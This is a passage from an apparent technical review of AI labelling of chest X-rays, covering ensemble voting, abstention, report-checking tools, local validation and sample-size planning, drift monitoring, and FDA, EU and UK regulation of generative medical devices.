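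Qwen2.5-72B scored 48.2 on the same measure with a prompt and one example, so a much larger model scored only slightly higher. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.9. All these scores depend on one LLM's judgement of the quotations, which no radiologist checked.

Evidence spans, the report text quoted to support each label, are an easy defence against invented findings, but a model can still misread the text it quotes. MAPLEZ, for example, mistook the real phrase "interval resolution of edema" for a sign of edema. Quoting the phrase would show a reviewer the mistake, but a missed finding has no quotation, so a reviewer who checks only the quotations will miss it.

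### Voting

An ensemble combines the answers of several models. The simplest method is to count votes, and the number of votes required determines whether missed findings or false reports become more common. Suppose three models label the same X-rays, and each wrongly reports a finding on 10% of the X-rays that do not have it. Each model detects 70% of effusions but 30% of fractures, and the models' errors are independent.

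| A finding counts if | False positives | Effusions missed | Fractures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, working alone, reports it | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Any of the three reports it | 27% | 3% | 34% |
| At least two report it | 3% | 22% | 78% |
| All three report it | 0.1% | 66% | 97% |

A majority vote among three models reduces both false positives and misses for effusions, because each model is right more often than wrong. For fractures, it removes false positives but increases misses, because two of the three models usually miss a real one. Majority voting therefore works worst for findings that the models tend to overlook.

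The six models in HalluCXR tended to miss fractures and pneumothoraces. Wang and Li tested voting among them and also tried two weighted votes. One gave more weight to models whose stated confidence was closer to their actual accuracy, and the other weighted each model by its past record on each finding.

| A finding counts if | Absent findings reported | Real findings missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
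| Any one of the six models reports it | 32.9% | 12.4% | 0.439 |
| At least two report it | 14.9% | 30.0% | 0.527 |
| At least three report it | 5.4% | 53.0% | 0.518 |
| At least four report it | 0.8% | 72.7% | 0.413 |
| All six report it | 0.0% | 85.1% | 0.259 |
| It wins a vote weighted by confidence | 9.9% | 35.8% | 0.563 |
| It wins a vote weighted by past record | 5.0% | 51.9% | 0.534 |

The paper's headline result is that an ensemble cuts invented findings by up to 84.8%, from 32.9% to 5.0%. The 32.9% comes from a rule that accepts every finding any of the six models reports, which must produce at least as many false positives as the worst single model. The reduction would be smaller compared with one typical model. The change that cut invented findings to 5.0% also raised the share of real findings missed from 12.4% to 51.9%.

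Weighting votes by confidence gave the best F1, 8.7% higher than requiring three votes and 6.8% higher than requiring two. Even with this weighting, about half the findings the ensemble reported were false.

The six models' errors were also substantially correlated. Wang and Li measured how much pairs of models erred on the same questions, using a coefficient that is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical patterns. It averaged 0.46 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.82. The highest value was for Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT, which both answered "yes" to nearly every yes-or-no question, and a second model with the same bias adds little to a vote.

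An ensemble of six models needs six runs per question. Wang and Li found that three of the models (BiomedCLIP, Gemini 3 Flash and InternVL2) kept 99.9% of the full ensemble's F1 with half the runs. They recommend using an ensemble only as a filter before a radiologist reads the X-ray, because a strict vote misses so much.

Running one model several times removes only its random errors. *Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods that look for disagreement among a model's repeated answers. Their AUC for detecting false content was 0.53 to 0.59, little better than chance, on reports that four models wrote for MIMIC-CXR X-rays. Another LLM supplied the reference labels, so these figures are approximate.

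ChestPheNoT discards any finding without a majority. A labeller could instead pass such findings to a person, which would take a little time but would keep a doubtful pneumonia from being left blank.

### Answer length and stated confidence

The length of an answer can help flag errors without a second model. Wang and Li found that answers with an error averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for answers without one. Length predicted errors with an AUC of 0.782 across all the models and up to 0.908 for a single model, InternVL2. The best cut-off, 745 characters, caught 68.7% of the faulty answers and wrongly flagged 10.7% of the others.

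Answer length is less useful within a single type of answer. Its AUC was 0.789 among differential diagnoses, 0.645 among descriptions and 0.449 among yes-or-no answers, which is slightly worse than chance. The five text-generating models wrote descriptions averaging 1,229 to 2,084 characters, so a cut-off of 745 would flag most of them and give a radiologist little help in choosing which to check.

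The link between answer length and errors is partly mechanical, because longer answers name more findings and a single error makes the whole answer faulty. Cutting answers short could therefore lower this error rate without making any individual label more accurate. A length check also offers little protection against missed findings, since an answer as short as "Normal chest X-ray" is the most dangerous one if the patient has a pneumothorax.

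A model's stated confidence is an even poorer guide. Wang and Li asked each model to give its confidence as a percentage. Qwen2-VL gave 100% confidence for 89% of its answers, and 73.6% of those answers contained errors. Filtering out its less confident answers would therefore leave most of the errors.

Calibration error measures the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 0 (no gap) to 1. It was 0.725 for Qwen2-VL, 0.411 for GPT-5.1 and 0.113 for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's figure is surprisingly low, because only 29% of its answers were free of errors and its average stated confidence would have to be about 40% or lower to match. More likely, the program could extract a confidence from only some of Gemini's answers. This also affects the ensemble, because the weighted vote with the best F1 used these calibration errors and gave Gemini 39.5% of the total weight.

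### Abstention on single findings

A model can also abstain, which means leaving a finding unlabelled and passing it to a radiologist. The decision normally depends on the probability the model calculates for the finding, which is a different number from the confidence it states in words. Entropy turns that probability, p, into a measure of uncertainty:

```
H(p) = −p·ln(p) − (1−p)·ln(1−p)
```

H is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and it reaches its maximum of 0.693 when p is 0.5. The program abstains when H is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.58, it abstains when p is between about 0.27 and 0.73, and with a threshold of 0.69, only when p is between about 0.46 and 0.54.

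A model's coverage is the share of predictions it makes rather than abstaining. Suppose a model labels 1,000 X-rays for one finding and gets 100 wrong. If it abstains on the 300 with the highest entropy, and these include 50 of the errors, coverage is 70% and the error rate on the other 700 falls from 10% to 50/700, or 7.1%. Abstaining on 300 at random would remove about 30 errors and leave the error rate at about 10%.

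Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, reports on a study in *Scientific Reports* that let a purpose-built classifier, DenseNet-121, abstain on unclear X-rays. When it labelled 70% of the NIH dataset and abstained on the rest, balanced accuracy rose by 7 to 9 percentage points for all four findings. Balanced error (100% minus balanced accuracy) fell by 25% to 36%. Together these figures imply that balanced error was still nearly a fifth after abstention, down from about a quarter.

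The paper behind this report appears to be a later version of a preprint, *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues, 2025), which used the same network, method and test datasets. The preprint's results were less consistent, with AUC on the remaining predictions rising in eight of 12 combinations of finding and dataset and falling in four.

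| Dataset | Finding | Abstained on | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Pleural Effusion | 3% | 0.907 | 0.911 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Consolidation | 2% | 0.829 | 0.830 |
| PadChest | Pleural Effusion | 36% | 0.890 | 0.886 |
| PadChest | Consolidation | 25% | 0.807 | 0.809 |
| NIH | Pleural Effusion | 46% | 0.809 | 0.786 |
| NIH | Consolidation | 43% | 0.733 | 0.680 |

Three of the four decreases were on the NIH dataset, where the later version reports gains for every finding. The two versions use different measures, and the team may also have changed the experiment.

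Aperstein and colleagues attribute the falls in AUC to differences between the NIH X-rays and the others. Rare findings could also contribute. A model seldom gives a high probability to a finding that was rare in its training data, so many real cases may score close to 0.5. Abstention passes those cases to a radiologist and keeps the real cases that the model scored very low, which lowers the AUC. Patients still benefit, because a radiologist now reads the real cases that the model was unsure about.

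The thresholds did not transfer well between datasets. Aperstein and colleagues chose them to keep abstention below a limit (25% by default), but the actual rate ranged from 1% to 46%. A hospital that copied a threshold could end up with a model that almost never abstains, or one that abstains on nearly half the X-rays. *Calibrated Selective Prediction Using Deep Ensembles* (2026) describes the same problem in a method that combines several separately trained networks, and recommends recalibrating the thresholds at each site.

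The work left for radiologists also depends on the number of findings. At 70% coverage per finding, the model abstains on 30% of labels. If it abstains independently on each of four findings, 76% of X-rays will have at least one label for a radiologist to fill in. With the 12 CheXpert abnormalities, 99% will. If abstentions cluster on the same difficult X-rays, as few as 30% of X-rays could need a radiologist. Abstaining on whole X-rays can be risky under the preprint's rule, which accepts an X-ray if the model is confident about even one finding. A confident "no edema" could therefore let a doubtful effusion label through.

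Abstention helps prevent both false positives and misses, but only when the model's probabilities reflect its uncertainty. Qwen2.5-VL was nearly certain of its wrong answers on pneumothorax. A probability of 3% for "yes" gives an entropy of about 0.13, far below every threshold Aperstein and colleagues used, so the model would not have abstained.

*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* shows the same limit in a vision-language model trained to classify brain scans. The model made 34 errors on 1,000 images. Abstaining on just 18 images caught 12 of the errors, but the other 22 remained among its answers.

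Entropy is also the same for a probability of 30% as for one of 70%, although a miss and a false positive rarely do equal harm. For an urgent finding such as pneumothorax, a hospital could instead send radiologists every X-ray with a probability above 5%. They would have more X-rays to check, but a pneumothorax that the model had rated 25% likely would no longer be dismissed.

### Checking the finished report

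Another model can check a finished report for errors using only its text. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 95,582 X-ray, CT and MRI reports from a hospital in Kunming, China. Two senior radiologists had found at least one error in 4.6% of them. They counted only errors detectable without the image, such as "left" for "right", a wrong unit, or a finding that the Impression leaves out.

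Qwen3 flagged 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of its flags were correct. That is about 51 flags per 1,000 reports, five of them false. Each report took about six seconds and cost less than half a US cent. On 300 faulty reports, the model correctly identified and classified 96% of the errors, while three radiologists reading the same text did so for 45% to 67%.

This kind of check can also improve report labelling, because CheXpert's rules cannot detect a finding that is missing from the Impression. If the radiologist corrects the omission before signing, the label will be right as well. But a text check cannot detect a nodule that the radiologist never mentioned, or show that a fluently described one does not exist.

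Zhou and colleagues' own method, CoEV, tests positive statements against the image. One program extracts each positive finding from the text, and another marks the area of the X-ray that the finding refers to. CoEV then blacks out that area and runs the vision-language model again. If the model still reports the finding, the statement probably did not depend on that part of the image. CoEV also checks whether each statement is factually correct.

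CoEV's AUC for detecting false content in reports on MIMIC-CXR X-rays was between 0.57 and 0.64 for the four models tested, which is weak but better than most of the methods based on repeated answers. One reason may be that models often still make correct statements when the relevant region is blacked out. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, covering the marked region changed at most about a third of the correct answers. CoEV needs an extra run for every positive finding, and it cannot detect missed findings because it tests only positive statements.

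Cheng and colleagues designed their checker, RAD-LINTER, to catch both kinds of error. An image classifier scores the X-ray for nine findings, and a small language model compares the scores with the report. The model flags a high score if the report denies the finding, leaves it out or hedges about it, and a low score if the report says the finding is present. In the test that paired real reports with scores from other patients, RAD-LINTER flagged 97.7% of the inconsistent pairs and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the consistent ones. A keyword-based program using the same scores flagged 85.5% and 24.4%, respectively.

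The language model's advantage came from interpreting how radiologists word their findings. When the image classifier gave a finding a high score but the report denied or did not mention it, the keyword rules did just as well, with 98.2% correct against the language model's 97.4%. A hospital that mainly wants to catch omissions may therefore get most of the benefit from simple rules and a good image classifier.

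RAD-LINTER's test results are weak evidence of how many real errors it would catch. Half the pairs in the test were inconsistent, whereas most real reports agree with their X-rays. Of the 131 test groups, 99 were for cardiomegaly or atelectasis and none were for pneumothorax. Cheng and colleagues also used only cases with clearly high or low scores for the finding in question, so they did not test the borderline cases where a radiologist would most want help.

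LungIMPACT gives a better idea of the workload in routine care. The software and the radiologist disagreed on nearly a third of X-rays, and few of those disagreements called for action. A checker also can't flag an abnormality that both the image model and the radiologist miss, as happened with the lung cancer patients in that trial whose X-rays both had classified as normal.

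## Validating a labeller before use and watching it afterwards

A labeller's accuracy and the right cut-offs vary between hospitals, so published scores are a poor guide to how it will do in a particular one. Each hospital therefore has to test a labeller on its own patients, and keep testing it, because the patients, the X-ray machines and the model can all change.

### Planning a local test

A test plan starts from one specific use, such as "moves adult emergency X-rays with a suspected pneumothorax to the front of the reading queue". Unlike "labels chest X-rays for pneumothorax", this names the patients and makes clear what a right or wrong label would do. The use also determines the reference standard. Radiologists have to read the images to check labels for a triage queue, but two people reading the text are enough to check labels used to search an archive of reports.

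The team then fixes the model version, the prompt, the image size, the cut-offs and the program that turns answers into labels. Changing any of these creates a different labeller, as the effect of a longer prompt on GPT-4o showed. Any prompt tuning should use separate X-rays, since tuning and testing on the same ones inflates the score.

The test set should contain every eligible X-ray from a chosen start date onward, including normal, blurred and bedside ones. X-rays that the model refuses to process should count as failures in the results, unlike in Güzel and colleagues' study.

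At least three radiologists should read each image without seeing the model's answer or each other's. They can settle disagreements by majority vote or discussion, but a same-day CT scan is a better reference where one exists. The team should report how often the radiologists agreed on each finding, because nobody can score a model precisely on a finding they disagree about.

The team also has to set the acceptable error rates before seeing the results. The limit on false alarms can come from the workload. A department that X-rays 300 patients a day and can tolerate six false alarms needs a specificity of about 98%. The limit on misses has to be much stricter if the software reports X-rays as normal on its own than if a radiologist still reads every one.

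Each finding needs its own score, but only the findings that affect decisions should have a pass mark. If a good labeller has an 80% chance of passing the test for each finding, and the results are independent, it has only a 7% chance of passing for all 12 abnormalities on the CheXpert list.

### How many X-rays the test needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of patients who have the finding. For an expected sensitivity Se and a 95% confidence interval that extends d either side of the estimate, the number of positive cases is:

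```
n = 1.96² · Se · (1 − Se) / d²
  = 3.84 · 0.90 · 0.10 / 0.05²
  ≈ 140
```

To estimate a sensitivity near 90% to within five percentage points, the team needs about 140 X-rays with the finding. If 1% of patients have it, the team must collect about 14,000 consecutive X-rays. If three radiologists each read all of them, they would make 42,000 readings, which would take 700 hours at a minute each.

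| Expected sensitivity | Positive cases, within 10 points | Positive cases, within 5 points | Consecutive X-rays at 1% prevalence, within 5 points | At 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 13,900 | 1,390 |
| 70% | 81 | 323 | 32,300 | 3,230 |
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 38,500 | 3,850 |

These numbers are enough to estimate sensitivity but not to show that it meets a required minimum. Suppose the whole confidence interval must lie above 85% and the labeller's true sensitivity is 90%. With 140 cases, the labeller would fail about half the time by chance. An 80% chance of passing requires about 360 cases, or 36,000 X-rays at 1% prevalence.

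Small samples give imprecise estimates of accuracy. AIRead found seven of the nine pneumothoraces in the Seoul study, which is 78%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 94% (by the Wilson method, which suits small samples better than the formula above). Subgroups have the same problem. If 14 of the 140 patients with a pneumothorax are over 80 and the labeller finds 13 of them, the interval runs from 69% to 99%. The team should still report this result with the counts, but it is too imprecise to show that the labeller works equally well for older patients.

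For a rare finding, specificity is much easier to estimate than sensitivity, since nearly all consecutive X-rays lack the finding. The estimate also needs to be more precise, because at 1% prevalence and 90% sensitivity, a fall in specificity from 99% to 98% lowers the positive predictive value from 48% to 31%.

### Enriched samples and how to correct them

Few hospitals can have radiologists read 14,000 X-rays three times, so the usual shortcut is an enriched sample, which has a higher proportion of positive cases than ordinary practice. The labeller's PPV on this sample is therefore too high and has to be recalculated for the local prevalence.

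Sensitivity can also be wrong if the team took its positive cases from old reports. The sample then leaves out every case that the reporting radiologist missed, and a model often misses those cases too.

Sampling from both groups and weighting the results corrects for this. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 consecutive X-rays, and the reports mention a pneumothorax in 200 of them. Radiologists reread all 200, plus a random tenth of the other 9,800.

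| | X-rays reread | Pneumothorax confirmed | Labeller found | Each X-ray counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report mentions it | 200 | 130 | 104 | 1 |
| Report does not | 980 | 7 | 2 | 10 |

The labeller found 104 of the 130 cases in the first group, or 80%. The seven cases in the second group represent 70, of which it would have found about 20, so the corrected sensitivity is (104 + 20) / (130 + 70), or 62%. The correction adds uncertainty, because finding one more of those seven cases would raise the estimate by five points. Rereading more X-rays from the second group would reduce this uncertainty.

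### What to watch once the labeller is running

Before anyone relies on the labels, the hospital can run the model on live X-rays without showing staff the output, a practice the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls shadow deployment. This exposes failures that do not appear in a curated test set, such as lost uploads, side views in place of frontal ones and labels that arrive too late to help.

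After launch, accuracy can drift as the hospital buys new machines, pneumonia becomes more common in winter or a new clinic refers different patients. Report labelling can also drift when radiologists adopt a new template. The easiest check is to count how often the labeller assigns each finding, but this detects false positives much better than misses.

If a hospital takes 3,000 X-rays a month and 30 show a pneumothorax, a labeller that finds 27 of them and wrongly marks another 93 X-rays will assign the finding 120 times. Chance alone would vary this count between about 99 and 141 in 95% of months. If specificity fell by two points, the count would rise to about 180 and stand out. If the labeller instead began to miss half of the 27 cases it used to find, the count would fall only to about 106, which is within the normal range, so nobody would notice.

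A provider can change a commercial model or its filters without changing the model's name. The hospital should use a dated version where the provider offers one, and rerun a fixed set of stored X-rays at regular intervals. Suppose 20 labels in a set of 500 change after an update, 16 from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. If the update had made no real difference to accuracy, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The team first has to run the old version twice to measure how much its labels vary without an update, because models such as GPT-4o can label the same X-ray differently on a second run.

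A random audit sample of 200 X-rays a month would contain about two pneumothoraces, too few to measure sensitivity. A better audit concentrates on X-rays where the label and the signed report disagree. Because both can be wrong, it also needs a random sample of X-rays where they agree, weighted as in the enriched test. The expert review in LungIMPACT covered only disagreements, so it could not catch cancers that both had missed.

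### When signed reports are the yardstick

An LLM can compare every signed report with the image labels each night at almost no cost. This helps detect sudden changes, but it measures agreement with the report and is affected by the omissions and wrong labels already described. The LLM that reads the reports can also change.

The comparison is least reliable where radiologists edit a model's drafts. Suppose 100 patients have a pleural effusion and the draft mentions 80 of them. If the radiologists add the other 20, the measured sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. If they add only 10, 90 reports mention an effusion and the measured sensitivity rises to 80/90, or 89%. The labeller appears to have improved because the radiologists have started to trust it too much.

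A hospital can avoid this by having radiologists read a random sample of X-rays without seeing the draft, or by checking X-rays against CT scans done the same day for other reasons. The patients who had CT scans are a convenient sample, but they will be sicker than average.

### Reporting guidelines and society advice

Reporting guidelines list what researchers should disclose, so that readers can judge a test. They do not set a pass mark.

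- **TRIPOD-LLM (2025)** covers studies of large language models. Researchers who follow it give the model's name and version, the prompts and how they developed them, and the instructions and qualifications of the people who labelled the data.
- **STARD-AI (2025)** covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. It extends an older checklist with items on how researchers collected and processed the data, how they tested the AI, and whether its errors differ between groups of patients.
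- **CLAIM (updated 2024)** covers AI in medical imaging. Researchers describe how they set the reference standard, how far the readers agreed, and which cases the model got wrong.

Many of the chest X-ray studies described earlier, including the two with conflicting results for Llama 2, would have been easier to interpret with these details.

Radiology societies also advise on whether a tool is fit for use. The Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology based its 2025 position, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports*, on a survey of 20 chest radiologists who had tried a drafting tool on 60 cases. According to a summary by jryoungw, in *AI-based report generation*, they reached a positive consensus on only two points. They agreed that the drafts were reliable for health screening, and that the tool was acceptable for screening in hospitals where a radiologist validates every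 report. They reached no such consensus for emergency rooms, wards or intensive care. Sixty cases are too few to measure accuracy in each setting, but the difference in the radiologists' ratings is a good reason to validate each setting separately.

### Which products regulators have authorised

The FDA has cleared software that detects findings on chest X-rays, and by September 2026 it had authorised more than 1,500 devices that include AI. None of them was a generative AI device, a US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive. South Korea has already approved a model that drafts reports.

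| Product | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Qure.ai qXR-Detect | Marks suspicious areas | FDA clearance, February 2026 |
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Marks four categories of finding | FDA clearance, September 2026 |
| Cognita CXR | Drafts reports | FDA Breakthrough designation, March 2026 |
| Aidoc First Read | Drafts reports | FDA Breakthrough designation, June 2026 |
| Harrison.ai draft reporting | Drafts reports | FDA Breakthrough designation, November 2026 |
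| Deepnoid M4CXR | Drafts reports | South Korean approval, June 2026 |

Both clearances came through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. DeepHealth's product uses a foundation model, which is trained broadly on large amounts of data and then adapted to particular tasks, but it detects findings and does not write text. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) lists the product's four categories as nodules, consolidation, abnormalities of the mediastinum and the hila (where vessels and airways enter the lungs), and abnormalities of the pleural space, such as pneumothorax. The clearance therefore does not cover cardiomegaly, fractures or support devices, and it would not cover filling in the CheXpert list.

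A Breakthrough designation gives a company closer and faster contact with FDA reviewers, but not permission to sell the device. According to Harrison.ai's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 16% of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation. Some of the others are recent and may still receive it. Two of Harrison.ai's four Breakthrough devices have clearance. Cognita CXR was reportedly the first generative model in radiology to receive the designation (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*).

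Drafting tools are harder to validate than detectors because they cover so many findings. Reuter (2026) reports in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* that First Read's drafts would cover more than 100. A tool that checked 100 findings with 99% specificity for each would add an average of one false finding to every normal X-ray. DeepHealth's technology chief, Sham Sokka, argues in Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) that drafting tools have to be highly specific as well as sensitive.

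The Korean approval of M4CXR was based on a retrospective trial at several hospitals. *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval* (Kim, 2026) reports that the model covers 41 types of finding, including normal ones, and that its rate of incorrect diagnoses was "not inferior" to that of radiologists' reports. Non-inferior means worse by no more than a margin set in advance. The strength of the result depends on that margin, which Kim does not give. The trial compared the model's drafts with radiologists' reports, so it does not show how accurate radiologists are when they edit the drafts.

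### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that has no legal force and is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper does not address whether putting its ideas into practice would require new legal powers.

The FDA proposes to judge risk by the harm a wrong output could cause and by how independently the software acts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence. The labelling examples here do not come from the FDA.

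| Level | Possible example in chest X-ray labelling |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | Lists findings beside the X-ray |
| Directs an action | Tells an emergency doctor to order an urgent CT scan |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Reorders the reading queue, which a radiologist can override |
| Fully autonomous | Reports an X-ray as normal without a radiologist |

Before a device goes on sale, the FDA would combine benchmark tests with confirmation on real patients or their data. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes methods including rerunning old cases, shadow deployment, clinicians' review of the outputs and prospective studies. The FDA has not settled how large the samples should be. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical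 Devices* (2026), from another law firm, points out that the agency has also not said how much evidence each level of risk would require.

The most contentious idea is to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The argument for it is that nobody can test every input to an open-ended model in advance. But monitoring is slow to detect rare, dangerous errors. The hospital with 30 pneumothoraces a month would need nearly five months to collect 140 cases, and somebody would have to check the X-rays independently to find them. Lenz adds that the FDA has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

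The discussion paper also covers changes made by the company that supplies the underlying model. A device manufacturer could agree a plan with the FDA in advance for the changes it expects to make, then make them without a new application. Model developers could also file confidential technical information with the FDA for device manufacturers to cite. The manufacturer would still have to evaluate the finished device, as Covington notes, even if the underlying model performs well.

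Opinions differ on who should do the monitoring. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, on the grounds that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but don't always do so, and that hospitals should vet the tools. Neither can do the job alone, because only the developer knows when the model has changed and only the hospital has the X-rays and reports that would show a fall in accuracy there.

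### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, software that supplies information for diagnosis normally falls into class IIa or higher under the Medical Device Regulation, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before the manufacturer can apply the CE mark. DeepHealth's European product has the mark, uses the same foundation model as the American one and analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year, according to Imaging Technology News. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also treats such devices as high-risk and adds duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The European Commission has since proposed delaying and lightening those duties.

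Great Britain has its own device regulations, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces, but it still accepts CE-marked devices. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling there have had to meet stricter requirements for monitoring their devices after sale.

### Why research labelling usually falls outside these rules

In all these places, a program is a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose or treat patients. A researcher who labels 200,000 old reports to train an image model has no such purpose, because nobody will use the labels to treat the people described in the reports. Privacy law, ethics review and the terms of the dataset still apply.

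The regulatory position changes if the labels are used in patient care. A hospital might run the same labeller over old reports to find patients whose lung nodules nobody followed up, and then invite them for a scan. US law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions from regulation as a medical device, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations. A report labeller that quotes its evidence might qualify, but an image labeller would not, because the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images.
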